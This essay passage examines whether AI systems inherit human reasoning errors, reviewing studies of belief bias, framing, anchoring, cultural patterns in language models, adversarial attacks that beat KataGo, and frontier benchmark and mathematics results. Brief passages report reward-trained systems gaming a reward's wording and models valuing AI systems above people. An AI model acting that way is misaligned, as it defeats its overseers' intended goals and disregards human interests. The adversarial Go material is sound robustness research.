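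The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that culture supplies ways of thinking as well as things to think about. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a specific ability to read, yet learning to read changes how the brain processes words. Heyes believes children also learn to imitate and to understand other minds largely from other people. Many psychologists think those abilities have a stronger genetic basis, but reading is enough to show that people can learn a mental skill from their culture.

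Formal logic is another such skill. The students in Evans and colleagues' experiment didn't apply it reliably, but we can recognize their mistakes only because earlier generations worked out and wrote down which conclusions follow from which premises. Writing out intermediate steps is also a learned technique, and it raised the score of Abreu and colleagues' model from 37% to over 60%. A system can inherit both belief bias and the means of detecting it from human text.

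Henrich's account also explains why useless practices survive. People who copy successful neighbours without knowing which of their habits matter will copy the useless ones too. Astrology can last for thousands of years because its predictions are too vague to fail clearly. A bad way of preparing manioc might last for generations because its effects are slow to appear. Where mistakes have quick and obvious consequences, as in hunting or boat-building, a tradition is more likely to be sound. Reinforcement learning similarly depends on feedback, so it should be least able to correct inherited errors where human culture has also had trouble correcting them, such as in long-term politics and raising children.

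## Controlled tests of language models for human errors and cultural patterns

Suppose a student and a language model each get 30 of the same 100 reasoning problems wrong. Their equal scores don't show that the model inherited the student's errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would still both miss about 9 of the same problems, since 30% of 30 is 9. If they both missed 25 of the same problems, they would clearly find the same problems hard, but that could be because some problems are hard for any reasoner, such as those with many steps.

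The evidence is stronger if the model gives the same *wrong answers* as people. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People solved about 90% of the puzzles in a supervised experiment and 80% in an online one, and those who failed often drew identical wrong grids. Even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible answers in ten colours, so a model would be unlikely to draw the same wrong grid as many people by chance.

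The model and the people might still have noticed the same tempting pattern independently. Experimenters therefore change the one feature that misleads people and keep everything else the same. Take this argument:

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. The same form of argument would prove that mice are insects, because all insects need oxygen and so do mice. Someone who accepts the argument about roses and rejects the one about mice is relying on belief, because the logic is identical. A third version with invented words, in which all glorps need zim and wugs need zim, shows how well they reason when belief can't affect the answer.

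A fair test of a model also needs new problems with the same structure as the well-known ones, a control that people mostly don't need. Versions of the rose argument appear in many books on reasoning, so a model might reject it from memory. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines Jev, a decision model that solved the bat-and-ball puzzle 500 times out of 500. That result shows little about Jev's reasoning, since the puzzle and its answer are widely available online.

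### Arguments with believable conclusions

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 language models 160 arguments to judge. They wrote 40 arguments by hand and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises reversed, and one with both changes. Each model judged every argument under 12 combinations of prompt and temperature. The study had no human participants, so the closest human comparison is with Evans and colleagues' students, who judged different arguments.

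| Correct answers | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Students in 1983 | 92% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 75% |

Belief bias has almost disappeared in the best models. Four of them scored less than two percentage points lower when logic and belief conflicted, and they gave the same answer for the meaningful and nonsense versions of at least 96% of the arguments.

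The results for the weaker models are harder to interpret. Poddar and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 models did worse on the conflicting arguments, and that the average gap across all the models was 10.8 points. But they counted every nonsense argument as unbelievable. Their totals imply that the "agreeing" group contained 64 invalid arguments and 18 valid ones, while the "conflicting" group contained 20 invalid and 58 valid. A system that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% (64/82) on the first group and 26% (20/78) on the second, and so would appear to have a large belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B, which accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, scored 82% and 35%. Its gap, the largest in the study, probably reflects a tendency to reject arguments. Gemma tended to accept them, which would explain why it did better on the conflicting group.

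This problem doesn't affect the best models, because they get nearly everything right and either habit would cause more errors. But the prompt also made the test easier by telling each model that it was an expert in syllogistic reasoning and asking only whether the conclusion followed. A model that passes can separate logic from belief, though like the imagined researcher, it might not do so during other work.

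*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that content also affects how models handle the inference rules of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if", "and" and "or". *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a study of models' internal workings, which found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with their knowledge of the world.

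The second paper was an entry in a 2026 competition that penalised systems for content effects. According to another entrant, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a system's score was

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + *C*)),

where *C* is the size of the content effect. If *C* is in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 when *C* is 0 but only 56 when *C* is 1. A penalty this steep strongly rewards removing the last traces of bias, although on a small test a difference of one point could easily be chance.

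The UFAL-CUNI team used a language model to translate each argument into formal logic, and a separate theorem prover then checked whether it was valid. The prover's result depends only on the argument's logical form, not on whether its conclusion is believable, so the only remaining risk is that the language model mistranslates a premise. This works for arguments that someone has already identified and that translate neatly into logic, but few arguments in research or politics are like that.

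### Famous experiments, with and without their names

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to distinguish real biases in language models from imitations of them. He ran each experiment in its textbook form and with invented content. The prompt named the experiment in half of the trials and presented the task as routine in the other half. Except in the conformity tests, he used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. He took the human figures from earlier research.

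He tested these four effects, among others:

- **Conformity.** Five scripted participants all give the same wrong answer to an easy question. The score is how often the model goes along with them.
- **Framing.** A disease will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study of 1981, 72% of people chose the certain option. When the same option read "400 people will die", only 22% did. The score is the difference, which was 0.50 in that study.
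- **Anchoring.** The score is the share of the gap between two anchors that carries over to the answers. If anchors of 100 and 1,000 led to estimates of 300 and 750, it would be 450/900, or 0.5.
- **Sunk cost.** People are more willing to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it. The score is the difference that past spending makes to the rate of continuing.

| | People | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named |
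|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Testing only the named textbook versions would have suggested that gpt-oss-120B conforms and responds to framing even more than people do, but both effects vanish without the names. In some of its conforming answers, the model gave the correct length of the line and then explained that it was following the group. Two Llama models hardly conformed, even when the prompt named the experiment. For gpt-oss-120B, the name seems to have worked as an instruction to behave like a participant, though Bose can't say whether the model recognised the study or just reacted to the word "conformity".

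A bias that a model acts out is different from an ordinary human error. The students who accepted bad arguments weren't playing a role. But if a user mentions framing effects while asking for medical advice and the model starts to show them, its advice will still be worse.

Anchoring followed a different pattern. The anchor had no effect on questions about facts the model had learned in training. When asked for invented quantities, such as figures for a made-up commodity, the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may be rational, because the anchor was the only information available. Anchors affect people to a degree between these two extremes, partly because people usually know something about the answer but not everything. A more revealing test would use questions that the model's training only partly covered, but Bose hasn't run one.

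*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) sets out another way to tell anchoring from sensible use of evidence. The experimenters present some anchors as informative and others as irrelevant, and calculate for each kind

(ln *E*<sub>high</sub> − ln *E*<sub>low</sub>) / (ln *A*<sub>high</sub> − ln *A*<sub>low</sub>),

where *A* is the anchor and *E* the estimate that follows it. The logarithms make the index depend on ratios, so that an error of a factor of two counts equally for large and small quantities. A sensible estimator who doesn't know the answer should give some weight to a colleague's figure and none to a number from a wheel of fortune. Its index should therefore be positive for informative anchors and near zero for irrelevant ones. An estimator that knows the answer may reasonably ignore both.

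The sunk cost fallacy is the clearest case of a human error this model lacks, since nothing Bose tried produced it. This may be partly because his descriptions stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be cheaper. In a real company, the person deciding usually has to work that out, and hope can distort the estimate. Bose also tested each effect with only one invented scenario.

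### Framing effects that people don't have

Older models responded to framing more like people do. *CogBias* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which gain and loss wording had an effect comparable to the human one, and sometimes a larger one in models finetuned on instructions. In the newer *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 trials of an edited framing problem, so its choices showed no framing effect, but the probabilities behind them did. The loss wording lowered the probability Jev gave the gamble by about 11 percentage points, whereas it makes people more willing to gamble.

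Framing can also affect questions that have a correct answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested simple number comparisons and found that the words "more" and "less" in the question pushed models towards wrong answers in a predictable direction. *FramingQA* (2026) used leading questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics that named either the right answer or a wrong one, and models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact. The paper distinguishes this from sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user to please them, because here the model reasons from a false assumption in the question.

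These errors matter more for the definition of superhuman intelligence than a reluctance to gamble does, because a person can prefer certainty without making a mistake, but 7 is greater than 5 however the question is worded. Arbital's idea of efficiency also excludes predictable errors of this kind. It is less clear whether they are *human* errors, because no one can compare the patterns until people have answered the same questions.

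### Whether longer reasoning helps

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower thinking can correct. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, provide a way to test whether the same holds for machines. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series with versions that answered directly. He gave them 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version containing, for example, an anchor. The bias score is

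*s* = *k*(μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>C</sub>)/(*n* − 1).

Here μ<sub>T</sub> and μ<sub>C</sub> are the average positions of the chosen options in the biased and neutral versions, *n* is the number of options, and *k* is set to 1 or −1 so that a positive score always means a shift in the same direction as in humans.

| Bias | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 |
| Availability | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 |
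| Confirmation | −0.14 |
| Framing | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 |

Only anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as in people, and it did so in all seven models. On a scale with 11 options, a score of 0.16 is a shift of about one and a half places. The anchoring effect fits Bose's results, because a management decision has no answer that a model could have memorized. Framing reliably shifted answers in the opposite direction from people. The other negative averages were too uncertain to rely on, because each bias was tested with only five decisions.

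The reasoning models were no less biased than the others. Their scores averaged 0.03 further from zero, which could easily be chance, and writing more didn't reliably reduce any model's bias. Asking a model to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth of the effect.

However, the models reasoned only briefly. Kraishan requested up to 8,192 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), but GPT-5.1 used about 118 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 620. His results therefore show that a paragraph or two of reasoning doesn't remove anchoring, but leave open whether an hour of reasoning would.

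The score for loss aversion also has a problem. Kraishan treats any shift as a response to something irrelevant, but he also suggests that a reasoner who maximised expected money would shift in the same way on these choices. If so, the two versions are not equivalent and the score may partly reflect good decisions. This is the old dispute about which departures from a standard count as errors. The problem doesn't arise in the same way for framing, because a reasoner who overcorrects for a frame is still letting the frame affect the answer.

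### Right answers from unintended rules

A test that counts only final answers can also miss errors. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three reasoning models to solve 480 grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. Each puzzle tests one simple concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". People saw the puzzles as pictures. In the main comparison, the models got each grid as a table of numbers from 0 to 9, one for each colour.

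OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule captured the concept the designers had intended. The rule was unintended or wrong for about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini, about 19% of those from Claude and 7% of those from people.

In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and has to return the middle one. A person wrote exactly that rule. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers and return the second. Claude's rule works on all the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it would fail on many other rows with an obvious middle.

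These errors arose in the machine and were not inherited from people, at least in their details. The people never saw the code numbers, which were arbitrary labels, so they could not have sorted the colours by them. A person given the same numbers might take the same shortcut, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

The gap between people and models is also less certain than it looks. About 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing, unclear or otherwise impossible to classify. If all of those had been unintended, the human figure would have been 26%, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could easily be well above 7%. The researchers also had no rules for the puzzles that people got wrong. They did check whether the models' stated rules accurately described what the models had done, and the rule matched the grid in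 over 90% of the cases they examined.

Wrong answers can also mislead, because a model may identify the intended rule but fail to apply it, as o3 often did when given the puzzles as images. It solved only 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may use better rules. But the same problem affects any claim that a system is superhuman because of its score. A system can meet a comparative definition while using an unintended rule, as long as its answers are right. Under an ideal definition, reaching the truth by a method that works only by luck is a mistake, even if the method hasn't yet produced a wrong answer.

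### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models have more consistent preferences, but *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the errors of larger models are often less consistent.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these and asked which one the model would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, because a model that always picks the first option has no real preference, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers *x* to *y*. They then fitted the formula

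*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)/√(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)).

Each event has an average value μ and a variance σ², and Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. If the average value is 2 for *x* and 1 for *y*, and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer *x* about 84% of the time. The more accurately a single set of values predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

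A simpler test measures how often a model's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced them in less than 1%.

Hägele and colleagues used tasks that have correct answers, including science questions and programming problems. They asked the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

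error = bias² + variance.

Here bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

Since it is a share, error-incoherence can rise while a model improves in every respect. Suppose that a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, and that a large one has 1 and 1:

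| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 9 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Large model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The large model is more accurate and scatters less, but a larger *part* of its remaining error is scatter.

Hägele and colleagues found something like this on hard questions. As models in the Qwen3 series got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with the length of the reasoning, partly because models think longer about harder questions. But even on the same question, a model's errors were more scattered in its longer attempts than in its shorter ones, while accuracy was similar.

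The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices, averaged over repeated questions, fit a single ranking. Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to one question vary when it gets the answer wrong. Similarly, a shopper could always rank cheeses in the same order and still add up her bill differently each time. The tasks also differed, because a model can choose between two short descriptions by answering with a single letter, which leaves little room for the long reasoning in which errors accumulated.

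Neither result shows that a model is free of human error. Preferences can be consistent and still be bad, and Mazeika and colleagues describe models that valued AI systems above people. A system that accepted every believable argument would also be perfectly consistent. Hägele and colleagues count any mistake that a model keeps making as "bias", whatever its source.

Hägele and colleagues' results are still mildly encouraging about inherited errors. Human biases are systematic, so this measure counts them as bias rather than variance. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance as models grew. Variance is also easier to deal with, because averaging several answers from the same model reduces it, as they confirmed. But their questions were not chosen to trigger human errors. A model could have little bias on ordinary science questions and a lot on arguments with believable conclusions.

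They go further and predict that advanced systems will fail more like industrial accidents than like agents pursuing a wrong goal, as long as developers train them towards the right one. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as the other errors shrink.

### How reasoning differs between societies

Most studies of human error tested students in rich Western countries, so the pattern of errors they found may be specific to that group. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many of those who had never been to school declined to answer because they had not been to Novaya Zemlya and seen the bears. They reasoned well about their own farms but hadn't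 learned the convention of accepting premises for the sake of argument, which schools teach and which the experiments on belief bias rely on.

*Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Norenzayan et al., 2002) compared Chinese, Korean and American students. The Chinese and Korean students relied on intuition more than European Americans did when it conflicted with formal rules, but the groups reasoned similarly when there was no conflict.

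Many such differences involve no error. When asked which two of a monkey, a panda and a banana go together, Americans more often choose the two animals, while Chinese people more often choose the monkey and the banana, because monkeys eat bananas. Psychologists call the first way of grouping analytic and the second holistic. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) found that bilingual people from mainland China and Taiwan grouped things by relationship more often when tested in Chinese than in English. These are averages, and people within each society differ a great deal.

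A system could therefore inherit both reasoning errors and cultural habits that aren't errors. A tendency to accept arguments because they are believable makes it wrong about logic, wherever the tendency comes from, while a tendency to group the monkey with the banana only makes it more like some people than others.

### Cultural patterns in models

An early study, *Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023), compared an OpenAI model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The model answered most like people in the United States and similar societies, and the resemblance weakened as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70. The model also tended towards the analytic style on a task like the one with the monkey. The model is now several generations old, but the study showed that "human-like" was too vague a description.

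Later work suggests that one model can have more than one cultural pattern. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Lu, Song and Zhang asked an OpenAI model the same questions in Chinese and in English. Its answers in Chinese were more holistic and put more weight on relationships with other people. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same difference. The OpenAI model was also more likely to recommend an advertisement about family or community when asked in Chinese.

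This resembles what Ji and colleagues found in bilingual people, and one would expect it if a model learns from Chinese and English text written by people with different habits. If the son who has been offered a job abroad while his mother is ill asked a model for advice, it might stress his duty in Chinese and his own plans in English. Neither answer need contain an identifiable mistake, but the advice would still depend on the language he used, which has no bearing on what he ought to do.

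*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of different countries with survey data on six dimensions of culture. The descriptions were all very similar, close to the middle of nearly every scale, and quite different from people's survey answers. Using the country's own language usually made the description more accurate.

Simple scores are misleading when models tend to give answers near the middle. Suppose a model gives every country 50 out of 100 for respect for authority. If one country's true score is 52 and another's is 85, the model will look well adapted to the first and badly adapted to the second, although it has learned nothing about either. The study therefore judges models on how far their answers move from the global average as well as on how close they come to the survey results.

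Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a more basic objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They argue that surveys of a model's cultural values assume that the results reflect the model rather than the design of the test, that agreeing with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular cultural perspective. They tested all three assumptions and found serious problems, including scores that shifted with the way a question was presented.

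People's answers also shift with wording, but usually around a fairly stable view. If Americans and Chinese people differ by an average of 0.4 points on a five-point question, and reversing the order of the options moves a model's answer by 0.5 points, a single version of the question can't show which group the model resembles.

This objection is strongest against studies that use one version of each question. It is weaker against a difference that appears across many measures and in models from two companies, as in Lu and colleagues' study, because random shifts would not consistently go in the same direction. Translation could still cause a consistent shift if the Chinese version of a question suggests something slightly different from the English one. A better test would use perhaps 20 wordings of each question in both languages, with some translated from Chinese into English and others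 from English into Chinese, and check whether changing the language affects the answers more than changing the wording does.

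## The record of systems that already surpass people

Go programs have been stronger than the best professional players for about ten years. That has given people time to search them for mistakes, so they are a good test of whether a system that outperforms people is also free of error. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones.

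### Strong programs that lose to weak ones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did. The challengers won nearly all their games, even when KataGo was running well above the level of the best human players. They won by steering KataGo into positions that it evaluated incorrectly. But they were bad at Go, and even amateurs could beat them.

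In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing a large group of stones. Searching more positions helped a little, but the challenger still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the challenger's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same approach to beat several more leading Go programs.

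KataGo didn't learn these mistakes from people's games, and Wang and colleagues describe them as quite unlike the mistakes people make. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the study, estimates that positions of this kind arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a program that learns from its own games sees few examples. It also never faces an opponent who would aim for such a position, because it plays only against itself. A person who learns at a club meets players who think differently. Learning without human examples kept KataGo from picking up human habits, but it also removed the variety of play that might have exposed KataGo's own weaknesses.

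### Repairs that only partly worked

KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training in late 2022. The original challenger then almost never won, but after the challenger was trained further, it won about half its games against the updated program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developers' own, which had been trained much further by then. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker to exploit weaknesses and training the defender to cover them. The third was a new program built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Stopping any particular known attacker was easy, but each defended program lost most of its games to at least one newly trained attacker. Some of these attackers won much less often when the defended program searched for longer before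 each move.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. People hardly notice the differences, and a novice can learn from a short explanation how to avoid them all. The programs were far stronger than the novice at Go overall, but they lacked the concept the novice learns and had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

### What "superhuman at Go" still means

Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's networks up to May 2024, so their results don't show how easy the current version is to exploit. In ordinary play, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2-1 in Seoul in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The newspaper also reports that KataGo had a 20-second time limit. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo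 Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) reports that he had put his chance of winning even with the handicap at about 10%.

Press accounts attribute Shin's success to months of study and solid play, with no sign of the trick that beat earlier versions. The match is therefore evidence about KataGo's margin over people, which may be smaller than the six stones some analysts had suggested. Three games are too few to establish the margin, and Shin said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that he couldn't be sure of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap. A commentator in the same article credited the result partly to ten years of training with AI. People had become better at Go by studying the machines, so a comparative definition has to specify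 the date of the tools that people may use.

Shin also thought that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Suppose KataGo can choose between a safe move that will certainly lose by two points and a trap that will lose by ten if Shin answers correctly but win if he doesn't. If he answers correctly 80% of the time, the trap gives KataGo a 20% chance of winning. But a program that evaluates moves as if its opponent played as well as it does will give the trap almost no chance of working. If this explains what Shin saw, KataGo's moves were close to correct but were not the best way to beat a person.

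Whether the Go program KataGo is superhuman depends on how one counts its losses. Its original developer, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who beat them, now prefers "typically superhuman". A program that wins every normal game but loses 95% of the games in which its blind spot comes up would lose about one game in a thousand if the blind spot came up naturally in 0.1% of games. It would lose 95% of its games against an opponent who could always trigger the blind spot.

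Wu's description seems right. KataGo is superhuman by a comparative definition that averages over ordinary opponents, and denying this because of a position that hardly ever occurs by accident would be unreasonable. But it is not efficient relative to people, since an amateur who knows about the blind spot can predict its mistakes. It also falls short of Yudkowsky's "weakly superhuman" grade, which requires a system to be better than most people *all* of the time.

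### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human examples. Earlier research had found traces of human concepts, such as king safety, inside chess programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't already have. They then tried to teach these concepts to four top grandmasters using example positions, and the grandmasters became better at solving positions of the same kind. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, note that all four had won world championship titles.

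The experiment is evidence that AlphaZero's ability includes concepts outside human chess culture, because if it only applied human concepts faster, these players should have had little to learn from it except to calculate further ahead. The evidence is modest because only four players took part and practice with similar positions might explain some of their improvement. Schut and colleagues also looked specifically for concepts that people could learn, so their success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts, may be an example of something harder to learn. Hewitt and colleagues say that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it.

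These concepts, like AlphaGo Zero's new moves, are some evidence against the strongest form of the Abstraction Barrier, the hypothesis that current systems can only combine human concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes that systems trained by reward can invent knowledge, but that they can also invent strategies that satisfy the wording of a reward and defeat its purpose.

Through self-play, AlphaZero thus learned ideas that world champions lacked, but KataGo failed to learn one that amateurs learn easily. Hewitt and colleagues describe the concepts of people and machines as two overlapping sets, and expect the differences to grow as machines become more capable. A system could correct a mistake that every human expert makes and still make one that no expert would.

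### Nearly perfect scores

Go and chess programs are narrow, but in 2026 general systems began to score near the maximum on tests that researchers had designed to be extremely hard for them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematical problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI rounds this to 98% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The test has only 43 problems, so each one is worth more than two percentage points.

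The test needed correcting because of human mistakes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems when it prepared the new version. Where the answer key was wrong, a system that reasoned perfectly would have lost marks, while one that repeated the problem writer's mistake would have gained them. A test can't show that a system is more accurate than the test's answer key. FrontierMath also marks final answers, so a full score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

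ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, tests whether a player can discover the rules and goal of small, unfamiliar games by trying things, without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's scores with two kinds of software around the model. With the standard software, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The other software uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. OpenAI lets users set how much reasoning the model does.

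| Reasoning setting | Standard software | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra at its maximum setting also used fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles, and the baseline for each level was the median among those who completed it. Beating that baseline is much easier than beating the best player. People can solve every game, but it's possible that no one person solved them all.

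TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even though only Sol had used the standard software.

Sol is also an example of failure alongside success. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Yet no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level of one of the games that ordinary people can solve. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI switched on the same two features.

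It is partly fair to say that Sol and Astra could already reason well enough and only needed a better memory, since the people in ARC Prize's tests didn't lose their train of thought between moves. But deciding what to write down is also a cognitive skill. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, and Astra's own notes, though unusually precise, were not enough for that. Oddly, a little reasoning gave a lower score than no reasoning with the standard software. Astra's errors, like the imagined researcher's, depended on its circumstances as well as its ability.

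Under the best conditions, Astra made almost no errors on either test. Both tests consist of closed problems with definite answers. ARC Prize says that its games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Mathematics that nobody has fully checked

Research problems have no answer key, so someone has to check the work. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians and noted that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review. Scientific American reports that expert reactions to the wider challenge ranged from shock that AI systems could produce any valid solutions to the view that they had struggled.

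A few months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an early version of Astra on long-standing open problems. Experts who went through the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. These citation errors don't make the proofs wrong, but they are basic mistakes for such difficult work, since supervisors teach research students to search the literature and give credit.

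The ten results were also a selection. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but didn't say how many others it had tried without success. The announcement could have looked the same whether Astra had solved ten of 12 problems (83%) or ten of 1,000 (1%). The results on the ten First Proof problems were less impressive but better evidence of reliability, because mathematicians chose the problems beforehand and everyone could see which ones the systems failed to solve.

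In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a newer, unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. TNW reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that OpenAI warns the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues recommend formal proofs because language models are too unreliable to trust unchecked. A model that makes frequent mistakes can still produce sound mathematics if a checker rejects every faulty proof. Together they come closer to the ideal of reasoning without human error than the model does alone. Besides bugs in the checker, the main remaining danger is a formal statement that doesn't express what its author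 meant. For example, a theorem about whole numbers might accidentally apply only to numbers that are both greater and less than 10. Since no such numbers exist, any conclusion about them follows, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of a worthless theorem.

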